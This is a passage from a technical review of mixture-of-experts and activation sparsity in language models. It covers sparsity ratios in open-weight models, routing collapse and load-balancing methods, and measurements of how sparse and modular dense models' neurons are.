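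Both findings could be right. If compute stays fixed while models grow, a larger model can train on a reasonable amount of text only by using a smaller share of its parameters on each token. Li and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter models about three times the compute of the 2-billion ones, which partly reduces the need to do this. They concede that the best share to use might shift for models much larger than theirs.

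They also suggest that below 10% active, a model has too few parameters at work to store knowledge well, and that above 50%, its experts specialise less. If so, the sparsity that performs best would also give the most distinct experts, which is relevant to interpretability. They didn't measure specialisation, so this is only a guess about why 20% works.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Experts may help some abilities more than others. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) added experts while holding active parameters fixed. Performance on memory-heavy tasks kept rising, while reasoning levelled off. They also proved that an MoE model whose experts are too narrow cannot solve some graph problems, however many experts it has, although a slightly wider dense model solves them easily. Adding experts increases storage capacity without widening the computation applied to each token.

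Li and colleagues' later benchmark results are mixed. The table compares 7-billion-parameter models after fine-tuning. The MoE models have 20% of their parameters active, and the dense model was trained with nearly twice as much compute.

| Benchmark | Dense | MoE, fresh text | MoE, repeated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 31.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
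| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | 32.3 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

With fresh text, the MoE model gained at least as much in mathematics as in knowledge, contrary to what Jelassi and colleagues' result would suggest. But it was also trained on more than twice as much text as the dense model, which could explain the gain.

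Away from the 20% optimum, the pattern looks more like theirs. After fine-tuning, sparser models overtook the dense model on knowledge but stayed well behind it in mathematics. Before fine-tuning, models with more than 20% active were better than the dense model on knowledge and worse on reasoning.

Li and colleagues conclude that repeating text harms knowledge and leaves reasoning mostly intact, but the evidence is thin. The MMLU score of 24.6 is no better than guessing on a four-choice test, but the CMMLU score did not fall. Among the reasoning tests, MuSR scores rose by 13 points while DROP scores fell by 4. All these models are weak by current standards, and differences of a point or two between them mean little.

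If experts mainly add stored knowledge, factual recall is the behaviour most likely to depend on particular experts. Reasoning would depend more on attention and the other parts of the model that every token shares, so an auditor would learn less about it from the routing.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

Developers have gone far below 20%. The largest model in the table is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its size and expert counts come from Kimi's announcement, and its active parameters come from 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news article on the model's technical report. The figures for the other models come from Meta's announcement, DeepSeek (2026), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) on a model by South Korea's SK Telecom, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the older Kimi K2.

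| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 | Kimi; 华尔街见闻 |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Meta |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 256, plus 1 shared | 8, plus 1 shared | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
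| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 1.4% and 2.9% | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8 | *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* |

The sparsest models that Li and colleagues trained, with 8.7% of parameters active, performed worse than dense models of the same size, and every model here is sparser still. But a dense model with K3's 2.78 trillion parameters was hardly a realistic alternative for Moonshot, because it would need about 27 times as much computation per token. Developers at this scale mostly treat computation as the scarce resource and accept a large memory requirement, which for K3 is 5.56 terabytes at two bytes per weight. SK Telecom made the same trade when it raised the number of routed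 experts from 192 in A.X K1 to 256 in A.X K2 and kept the active parameters at 33 billion.

Routing sparsity is common in practice because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, whereas the weight-sparse training of Gao and colleagues increases it.

The trend makes some interpretability work harder. In each layer, K3 can choose 16 of its 896 experts in about $7 \times 10^{33}$ ways, compared with 1.4 trillion for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Also, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers of that model family pick experts using a fixed hash of the token's identity. Those layers send a given token to the same experts in every sentence, so its routing there reveals nothing about context.

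Open-weight models continue to appear quickly. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports one from October, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. The developers of those closed models mostly don't disclose their designs, so outsiders generally can't tell how many experts such a model has or how many it uses per token. Research on what experts do therefore relies on open-weight models and on smaller ones that researchers train themselves.

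## Training experiments: routing collapse and load balancing

An MoE model benefits from its extra parameters only if it uses them, and training does not guarantee this. The router's weights start out random, so some experts happen to receive more tokens than others. An expert learns only from the tokens it processes, so these experts improve faster. Sending tokens to them then lowers the loss more than sending tokens elsewhere, so training raises the router's scores for them and they receive even more tokens. The other experts receive too few tokens to catch up. This is called routing collapse, and it leaves most of a layer's parameters taking up memory but contributing little.

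Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small MoE models in which each token uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. An even split would send 12.5% of the tokens to each expert. Without a balancing mechanism, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer soon processed between 96% and 99% of the tokens. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces the problem to two experts and finds that positive feedback alone can switch the load abruptly from even to uneven. The switch shows hysteresis, so weakening the feedback afterwards may not restore the balance.

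Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a model with 314 billion parameters, warns that experts can converge on similar functions even when they receive equal numbers of tokens. To detect this, the developers average each expert's output over its tokens and compare the averages by cosine similarity. They regard a similarity below 0.5 as healthy and one above 0.8 as severe redundancy.

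In 2022, Chi and colleagues described another kind of collapse, which affects the token vectors. Training moves each vector towards the direction that the router associates with the chosen expert. If this goes too far, the vectors crowd around a few expert directions and have less room for other information.

### The balancing loss

The standard remedy for routing collapse is to add a penalty for uneven routing to the training loss. For $N$ experts, Cai and colleagues give it as

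$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router's softmax gives that expert over the same batch. Developers usually multiply the penalty by about 0.01 before adding it.

In a layer that routes each token to one of four experts, equal use makes every $f_i$ and $P_i$ 1/4, so the penalty is $4 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{16} = 1$. If every token goes to the first expert, with an average probability of 0.7, the penalty is $4 \times 1 \times 0.7 = 2.8$. Once multiplied by 0.01, the penalty for total collapse in this layer is only 0.018 higher than the penalty for perfect balance.

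The penalty needs $P_i$ because $f_i$ cannot train the router by itself. It is a count of selections, and a tiny change in the router's weights normally leaves every selection as it was, so its gradient is zero. The probabilities do change smoothly. Training therefore treats $f_i$ as a constant, and the gradient reaches the router only through $P_i$:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial P_i} = N f_i$$

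The load-balancing loss pushes the busiest expert's score down most strongly. Suppose the router in the collapsed layer gives every token probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Backpropagating through the softmax gives a token's gradient as $0.7 \times (4 - 2.8) = 0.84$ on the favoured expert's score and $0.1 \times (0 - 2.8) = -0.28$ on each of the others. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first score and raises the other three, even though those experts have processed no tokens.

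However, this push is unrelated to predicting text, so it can send a token away from the expert that would have handled it best.

### Capacity limits, expert choice and biases

A capacity limit caps how many tokens an expert may process in one batch. Once an expert is full, the layer drops any further tokens routed to it, and they continue along the residual stream without that expert's contribution. This keeps the hardware evenly loaded, but the dropped tokens get less computation. If the cap is 1.25 times an equal share of the batch and an expert is sent five times an equal share, the layer drops three quarters of that expert's tokens.

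Expert-choice routing reverses the selection. Each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens, so the loads are always equal. But finding those tokens requires the whole sequence, and a model generating text doesn't have the later tokens yet. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note that later work solved this with extra routers and training phases, but only for models with two experts.

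DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, balances its experts mainly by adjusting the selection directly, and most recent open models have followed it. Each expert has a bias $b_i$, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it picks the top $k$ and leaves out when it weights their outputs. After every training step, the bias moves by a fixed amount $u$, usually 0.001:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\text{sign}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N} - \ell_i\right)$$

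Here $\ell_i$ is the expert's share of all selections in the batch. An overloaded expert's bias falls and an underused expert's bias rises. The bias has no gradient, so it doesn't interfere with the language-modelling objective as the penalty does. Some developers use both the bias and the penalty.

The bias can be slow to correct an imbalance. If one expert scores 0.1 higher than another on every token, their biases have to move 0.1 apart, which takes 50 steps at 0.002 per step. In some of Hernanz's runs the gap had to reach about 0.8, which takes at least 400 steps. Until the gap was wide enough, the busiest expert in the first MoE layer averaged four to seven times its fair share.

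Fixed steps may also prevent the biases from settling. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, had unstable routing in their first attempts to train a model with 400 billion parameters. An expert slightly above its fair share gets the same correction as one far above it, so they suspected that the biases were overshooting back and forth. In place of the sign they used

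$$\tanh\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{\bar{n} - n_i}{\bar{n}}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the expert's token count, $\bar{n}$ is the average count and $\kappa = 2$. An expert 5% above its fair share now gets about a tenth of the largest possible correction, and one at double its fair share gets 96% of it. They also averaged the corrections over time. The final run had no loss spikes, but Hernanz points out that the developers made six changes at once and did not test which of them helped.

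### Failures in large training runs

Balancing still fails in large runs, most often in the first few MoE layers. Motif Technologies gave the earliest MoE layers a balancing penalty up to 2.4 times as strong as the default, in addition to the biases, but their routing still collapsed occasionally. Each time, the developers overwrote the layer's router and biases with those of a neighbouring layer that was working well. They saw no further collapse after these replacements.

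Hernanz summarises several more cases from developers' reports. In preliminary runs of Laguna M.1, experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens. The collapse spread through the first three MoE layers until training diverged (the loss rose out of control). In the first MoE layer of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert handled 4.8 times its even share of tokens early in training and about 12 times its even share after 12 trillion tokens. In the median layer, the figure stayed near 1.2. NVIDIA noticed the imbalance only while looking for the cause of a later divergence.

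Balance can also break down in reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. *ReLibra* (2026) notes that developers drop the balancing losses and biases at this stage, since the experts already have their roles, and that the loads then fluctuate more because the tasks cover narrower subjects. During MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning, one expert reached 16 times its fair share of the load, and the developers froze the router.

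The feedback between use and quality may not explain all of these failures. Hernanz compared two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. AdamW, the older standard, tends to give busier experts larger updates, while Muon, which most leading open MoE models now use, gives every expert an update of about the same size. If collapse came mainly from busy experts learning faster, Muon should have helped. Muon reduced the correlation between an expert's load and its update size from 0.38 to 0.02, but the first MoE layer became harder to balance in every comparison at the tuned learning rates.

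Hernanz traced most of this to the router's inputs. With Muon, the vectors entering the first router had a large component in common, so the router gave the same experts high scores for every token. Hernanz cites a proof that the balancing loss can train a router to ignore such shared directions. Subtracting the average vector from the router's input reduced the busiest expert's load from 3.3–4.7 times its fair share to about 1.1 times, and changed the loss by less than 0.003.

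So a preference shared by all tokens can overload an expert even when busy experts don't get larger updates. Hernanz suspects that uneven loads also strengthen the preference, but did not test this. The models were small, with at most 108 million active parameters, and the runs with the subtraction lasted only 3,000 steps.

### Balancing over small and large batches

The loss and the bias both depend on token counts over a batch, and the choice of batch affects what the experts learn. Large training runs split each batch across many processors, so each processor handles a micro-batch of a few sequences. Qiu and colleagues found that most open-source training frameworks computed the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. But a micro-batch often contains text from a single domain. If a micro-batch is all code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code evenly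 over all the experts, and the same happens with a micro-batch of French.

Suppose a layer with four experts sends code to the first two and French to the other two, evenly and with full confidence. The penalty within the code micro-batch is $4 \times (\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2}) = 2$, and the French micro-batch also gives 2. Over both together, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, so the penalty is 1. Specialised routing can therefore appear badly unbalanced when measured over small batches of one kind of text, even if it is perfectly balanced over a larger mixed batch.

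Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, had the processors share their counts so that the penalty applied to all or a large part of the global batch. The table gives their models' perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences counted together | Perplexity, smaller count | Perplexity, larger count |
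| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 billion, 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 or 512 | 8.167 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion, 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 or 512 | 7.347 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion, 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 or 512 | 5.778 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion, 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 or 128 | 5.862 | 5.779 |

Counting more tokens also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could have explained the gain. To check, Qiu and colleagues drew random tokens from the whole global batch, but only as many as a micro-batch holds. The smallest model then reached a perplexity of 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so the gain came almost entirely from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Weakening the small-batch penalty did not match this, reaching 8.154 at best. DeepSeek's bias method was just as sensitive to the choice of batch, with a perplexity of 8.521 when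 load was balanced over small batches and 8.080 over large ones.

Training is slower, however, because loads within each micro-batch become less even and some processors wait for others. The largest model trained 5.8% more slowly. Adding back a very weak small-batch penalty reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

Expert specialisation changed more than perplexity did. With small-batch balancing, experts were selected at nearly the same rates for literature, code and mathematics, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With large-batch balancing, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, and few of these were among the most-used experts for code. General English text, which mixes many subjects, had few experts with high selection frequencies.

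Early in training, the model's routing also became hard to change. When Qiu and colleagues switched from small to large batches a tenth of the way through a run, perplexity improved only about half as much as when they used large batches from the start.

They measured specialisation only by how often the router selects an expert, which doesn't show what the expert does with those tokens. Still, the comparison changes only how the balancing loss counts tokens, so it is good evidence that balancing can suppress specialisation by topic. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the global batch.

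### Does the router need to learn?

Fixed routing avoids the feedback because a router that doesn't learn can't start sending more tokens to the experts that improve fastest. In 2021, Roller and colleagues assigned tokens to experts with a fixed hash function, a rule that scatters inputs over a set of slots. DeepSeek-V4 still uses this method in its first three MoE layers, where balancing tends to fail.

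Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, tested how much model quality depends on the kind of routing. Their models had 76 to 84 million parameters and single-neuron experts, with 1,024 experts per layer in the main comparison. They trained the models on 1.64 billion tokens, about 14 passes through a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The main router projects each token into a 64-dimensional space and picks the experts whose learned directions are closest to the projected token. The study compared five versions of this router. One picks 12 experts at once, another picks 4 experts three times and updates the token between rounds, and the other three modify these two. Across 15 runs, the versions' perplexities were within one point of each other.

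| Routing | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Standard learned router | 32.76 |
| Five versions of the 64-dimensional router | 33.93 to 34.72 |
| Random directions, frozen throughout training | 35.03 |
| Hash function | 36.04 |
| Dense model with the same active neurons | 34.49 |
| Dense model with the same total parameters | 29.36 |

The standard router had 5.3 times as many routing parameters as the 64-dimensional one. When Ternovtsii and Bilak enlarged the 64-dimensional router to match, it reached 33.14, so most of the standard router's advantage came from its size.

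The paper describes the loss of quality under fixed routing as graceful, at 1.1 to 2.2 points relative to the best 64-dimensional router. Relative to the standard router, the losses are 2.3 points for frozen routing and 3.3 for hashing. Both fixed methods also did worse than a dense model with the same number of active neurons, so at this scale fixing the routing cancelled the whole advantage of having more experts. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the exact form of a learned router matters little.

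The experts contributed to these models' predictions. Removing their output raised the perplexity of the best 64-dimensional model from 33.9 to 494.5. Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared experts from two runs with different random starts. The experts' weights were no more similar than expected by chance, but their effects on which words the model predicts were partly similar. For each expert, they listed the 20 words it promotes most and found the closest matching list in the other run. The overlap averaged about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0003 for random lists.

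They do not claim that any of this holds for models with billions of parameters. They ran each fixed method and the standard router only once, and all the models scored near chance on standard benchmarks. One-neuron experts are also far simpler than those in current models, although a smaller test with 16-neuron experts gave similar results for two of the learned versions.

### How balancing shapes an expert's role

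The frozen router is the most informative case for interpretability, because its experts learned to do useful work even though it assigned tokens by fixed random directions. An expert's role therefore depends partly on which tokens it receives, and the balancing method helps determine that. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small-batch balancing partly explains why researchers found little specialisation by topic in earlier models such as Mixtral. If so, those findings partly reflect how developers trained the models and are weaker evidence of how much experts can specialise.

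Balanced loads also limit how narrow an expert can be. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert with an even load processes 6.25% of all tokens. A subject that makes up 0.5% of the text can fill at most 8% of that expert's load, so the expert must also process other text. In Kimi K3, an even load is 1.8% of tokens, and the same subject could fill 28% of it. A very common subject has to be spread over several experts. In practice, loads are not perfectly even, and *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) argues that mild imbalance is natural in a well-trained model whose experts specialise.

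Repairs can also change experts' roles. When Motif Technologies copied a router from one layer to another, the repaired layer began sending tokens to its experts using scores learned for the other layer's experts. These experts presumably had to adapt, and someone examining only the final weights could not tell why.

The bias in DeepSeek's method also means that the router may not select the expert with the highest raw score. Hernanz cites an audit of released models by Jin and colleagues, which found that adding the biases excluded the highest-scoring expert for most tokens in some layers of Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. This almost never happened in DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Inferring an expert's role from raw scores would therefore give wrong results for most tokens in the affected layers, so researchers would need to record which experts actually ran.

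## Measurements: how sparse dense models already are

Researchers can measure sparsity in a dense model, which has no router, by counting how many neurons are active for each token. This is easiest with ReLU neurons, whose outputs are often exactly zero.

### Zeros in ReLU models

Li and colleagues found that an average of 2.7% of neurons were active in T5-Base, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%. They named this sparsity the lazy neuron phenomenon. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so a token activates about 83 per layer on average. Larger models were sparser. In a 32-layer version of T5, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons but raised their number.

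Li and colleagues passed about 410,000 tokens through the first layer of T5-Base to check whether the low average came from a few neurons that are always on and many that never are. They found that every neuron was active at least once, and 99% were active on more than 1% of the tokens. A few were active on around half of the tokens, but 93.5% were active on fewer than 10%. In *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, Ren and Liu (2025) found neurons that never respond, using transformers small enough to test on every possible input. The number of these dead neurons tended to jump when the training loss spiked.

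Sparsity doesn't require meaningful data. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on entirely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Random images also produced sparse activations. The researchers suspect that the training process itself causes the sparsity, and they showed for a simplified model that the first gradient steps push activations down. A low count of active neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model has divided its work into parts.

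### Splitting a trained layer into experts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, tried to find such parts by converting trained dense layers into something like MoE layers. In T5-Large, they divided each layer's 4,096 neurons into 128 groups of 32. Their best method put neurons together if they tended to be active on the same inputs. For each pair of neurons $n$ and $m$, they added up the products of the two activations over the training data:

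$$w_{nm} = \sum_x h_n(x)\, h_m(x)$$

Pairs of neurons that were often strongly active together got high scores. An algorithm then split the layer into equal-sized groups, keeping as many high-scoring pairs together as it could. A simpler method clustered neurons with similar input weights.

Next, they trained a small router for each layer. It predicts each group's total activation from the layer's input and runs only the groups with the highest predictions. The neurons keep their original weights, so running every group would reproduce the dense layer exactly.

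The converted models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, kept nearly 98% on two language-understanding tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30% to 40%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned each model for the task it was tested on, so a model that must handle any text might need a larger share of its neurons.

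They took this as confirmation that the layers contain functional partitions, but their comparison with random groups weakens that conclusion. The table gives accuracy for T5-Large using 20% of its neurons. "Best groups" means choosing groups after computing every activation, which saves no computation but shows the accuracy a nearly perfect router could reach.

| Grouping | Reading comprehension, best groups | Reading comprehension, trained router | Inference between sentences, best groups | Inference between sentences, trained router |
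| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80.0 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 84.1 |
| Similar input weights | 80.9 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Active together | 80.8 | 79.0 | 89.1 | 87.5 |
| Original dense model | 81.3 | 81.3 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

When the best groups were chosen, random grouping lowered the reading comprehension score by only 1.3 points. So a fifth of the neurons is nearly enough however they are grouped, probably because a few strong activations account for most of the layer's output. Grouping by activity mattered more when a trained router chose the groups, and it then scored 4 points higher than random grouping. This suggests that the activity-based groups reflect some real structure, since they were easier to predict.

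### Gated layers and critical sparsity

These methods depend on exact zeros, which most current models don't produce. According to *Prox* (2026), the most common feed-forward design is SwiGLU, used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Its activation function is $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives −0.14 at $z = -3$, where ReLU gives 0. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that 85.7% of activations are exactly zero in squared-ReLU neurons, compared with about one in 85 million in SwiGLU neurons.

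Zhang, Lin and colleagues had this problem with BERT, an older Google model whose activation function, GELU, also outputs small negative values. They replaced GELU with ReLU and trained the model for 400 more steps before splitting the layers.

Small activations may still be unnecessary. In the partial-gating experiments, zeroing the smallest half of the SwiGLU activations raised perplexity only from 13.97 to 14.02, while zeroing 80% raised it to 14.96. How sparse a gated model is therefore depends on how large an increase in perplexity one accepts.

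Szatkowski and colleagues fixed that tolerance at 1% of accuracy. For each token and layer, their method keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a share $p$ of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose eight neurons have activations of 5, 3, −1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04. The absolute values sum to 10, so at $p = 0.9$ the method keeps the first three and zeroes the other five, making the layer 62.5% sparse. Szatkowski and colleagues tried a range of values for $p$, using the same value in every layer, and recorded average sparsity and accuracy on nine standard benchmarks. They call the highest sparsity within the 1% tolerance the model's critical sparsity.

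The table gives the critical sparsity of the neurons' final activations, after the gate's multiplication. Instruction-tuned models are versions trained further to follow requests.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 84.1% |
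| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 68.8% |

Sparsity rises steadily with size in Gemma and Llama but unevenly in Qwen, whose layers don't widen in proportion to model size. As with T5, a larger model needs more neurons, but they make up a smaller share of its total. The base version of Gemma 3 needs about 3,400 neurons per layer at 1B parameters and about 5,600 at 27B.

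By this measure, the gated models in the table need between 16% and 56% of their neurons, far more than the 2.7% in T5-Base, though the two figures measure different things. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their result as a lower limit on sparsity, because a rule tuned to each layer might remove more neurons.

A 1% tolerance may be too lenient for an auditor, because a behaviour that appears in one conversation in ten thousand could disappear without changing the average score on nine benchmarks.

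Critical sparsity also depends on the task. Models usually tolerated more sparsity on tasks they were good at. LLaDA-8B, which generates text by refining a whole passage over several steps, tolerated 83% sparsity on questions about everyday physical situations but only 51% on working out what a pronoun refers to. In a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, higher sparsity made the answers longer, and on a knowledge test many of them exceeded the length limit. Settings chosen on one kind of text may therefore remove neurons that are important for another.

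The individual experts in mixture-of-experts models are also sparse. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts tolerated at least as much sparsity as dense models do, and a few in each layer tolerated much more. Many neurons therefore do little even in the experts that run on a token, so knowing which experts ran only partly narrows down which neurons mattered.

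### Recent models with exact zeros

Some developers have returned to ReLU-like functions. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B uses squared ReLU, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured an average of 92.7% exact zeros in its feed-forward layers. The average hardly varied between batches of text, with a minimum of 91.8%. Each of these layers has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 are active on a typical token. In a much smaller model they trained themselves, the share of zeros rose from about 50% to 82%.

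Google's Spark Transformer has sparsity built in. You, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spark Transformer*, trained it with the same data and procedure as Gemma 2 2B, but with only 8% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer active. To choose them cheaply, the layer splits its 2,304-number input $q$ into two parts:

$$y = V\left(\sigma(\text{Top}_k(K_1^\top q_1)) \odot K_2^\top q_2\right)$$

The first part, $q_1$, has 1,024 numbers and gives every neuron a provisional score. The layer keeps roughly the top 1,106 of 13,824 neurons and uses the remaining numbers, $q_2$, only for those. With these sizes, the layer needs about 28% of the usual arithmetic.

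Sorting thousands of scores for every token would make training more than ten times slower. Chong You and colleagues instead treat the scores as normally distributed and set a threshold from their mean and standard deviation. To keep the top 8% of scores, the threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean.

The finished model nearly matched Gemma 2 on standard benchmarks. In shorter training runs, switching Gemma to ReLU or keeping only the largest activations gave clearly worse results. High sparsity therefore need not reduce quality much if the model is trained with it from the start.

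### Why scattered zeros save less time

Spark Transformer also limits how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. Together, the two changes cut the arithmetic by a factor of 2.5, but text generation was at most 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a GPU. Szatkowski and colleagues put the usual speedup from activation sparsity at 1.3 to 1.5 times. In the *MoEfication* experiments, using a quarter of the feed-forward neurons halved the total arithmetic and nearly doubled the speed on a CPU, but a GPU ran only 1.2 times as fast. Attention and other parts outside the feed-forward layers accounted for a third of the original arithmetic, so removing the feed-forward layers entirely would have cut the total only by a factor of three.

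One obstacle to skipping inactive neurons is that a gated layer must multiply the input by its first two weight matrices before a neuron's final activation is available (*SGA-Sparse*, 2026). Those multiplications are two thirds of the layer's work. Skipping more requires predicting which neurons will be inactive, which adds computation and can be wrong. An MoE router chooses experts before any of them run, and the model trains with that choice, so the router doesn't have to predict a dense result.

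GPUs and similar chips are also fastest at multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers. An expert is one such block, while active neurons are scattered through a matrix. Chong You and colleagues say that grouping neurons into experts therefore suits these chips but makes the model less flexible. They describe Spark Transformer as the extreme case of many small experts, in which every neuron is its own expert.

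Processing many tokens at once adds to the difficulty, because different tokens use different neurons. If 64 tokens each used 8% of a layer's neurons independently, together they would use 99.5% of them, and the chip would have to read almost the whole matrix. Tokens in an MoE model also spread over many experts, but the chip can process those routed to the same expert together as a block. Spark Transformer still processed prompts 1.86 times as fast on a CPU in chunks of 64 tokens, presumably because skipping arithmetic saves time even when the chip has to read the weights.

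During training, Zhu and colleagues use the zeros only to save memory. Their method stores the nonzero activations compactly and computes the layer in full, which reduces the memory needed per token by about 30% and leaves the speed almost unchanged.

### Do the active neurons form separate circuits?

If each token uses few neurons, each behaviour may have its own neurons. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, tested this in T5 with 576 narrow abilities. Most required distinguishing two senses of a word, and the rest required recognising true facts of a given type or doing a standard classification task. For each ability, they found the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best predicted the right answer. They then split the layer into 16 groups using the *MoEfication* method and counted the groups with significantly more of these neurons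 than expected by chance.

| Kind of ability | Specialised groups, random split | Specialised groups, *MoEfication* split | Concentration in specialised groups, *MoEfication* split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word senses | 25.2% | 33.8% | 2.0 times an even spread |
| Facts | 6.1% | 21.4% | 2.7 times |
| Classification tasks | 0.7% | 12.0% | 3.3 times |

Neurons with related uses therefore do cluster. But each group holds only a sixteenth of the layer, so a group with 3.3 times its proportional share of the neurons tied to classification tasks still contains only about a fifth of them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues also found neurons that rank in the top 1% for quite different abilities, such as both recognising facts and classifying text.

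They then added noise to the groups that best predicted the answers on four classification tasks. Disturbing a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all the groups in the model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30 points, to chance. At higher levels of disturbance, this did more harm than adding noise to the same number of individually selected neurons, which suggests that neurons in a group work together. But performance also fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, so the groups can't be circuits for particular tasks.

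Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture. They clustered neurons by their input weights and recorded which groups responded in eight tasks. One group was active in all eight. Another was used heavily in one paraphrase task (spotting duplicate questions) and one task testing logical inference between sentences, but hardly at all in a second task of each kind. That group does not correspond to paraphrase or inference as people would define them.

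Running only the best-matching of their neuron groups during fine-tuning raised BERT-Large's average score from 84.4 to 85.1, while random groups did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The gain remained after they merged the groups back into a dense layer, but grouping only at test time didn't help. So the groups reflect something about which neurons interfere with one another in training, but the experiment doesn't show that each group performs a separate function.

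A neuron can be inactive on most tokens and still have many uses, so low activation is compatible with heavy sharing. If a layer handles $B$ kinds of input and each kind activates a share $a$ of the neurons, the average neuron is active for $aB$ kinds. With T5-Base's activation rate of 2.7% and 10,000 kinds of input, the average would be 270 kinds per neuron. The theory of shared neurons relies on the same arrangement, in which the combination of active neurons identifies the feature.

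The counts from T5-Base support the same conclusion. Almost every neuron in its first layer is active on at least 1% of tokens. If a behaviour occurs on one token in ten thousand, such a neuron could be active every time it occurs, and at least 99% of the tokens that activate the neuron would still be unrelated to the behaviour. Deleting the neuron to remove the behaviour could disrupt all its other uses.

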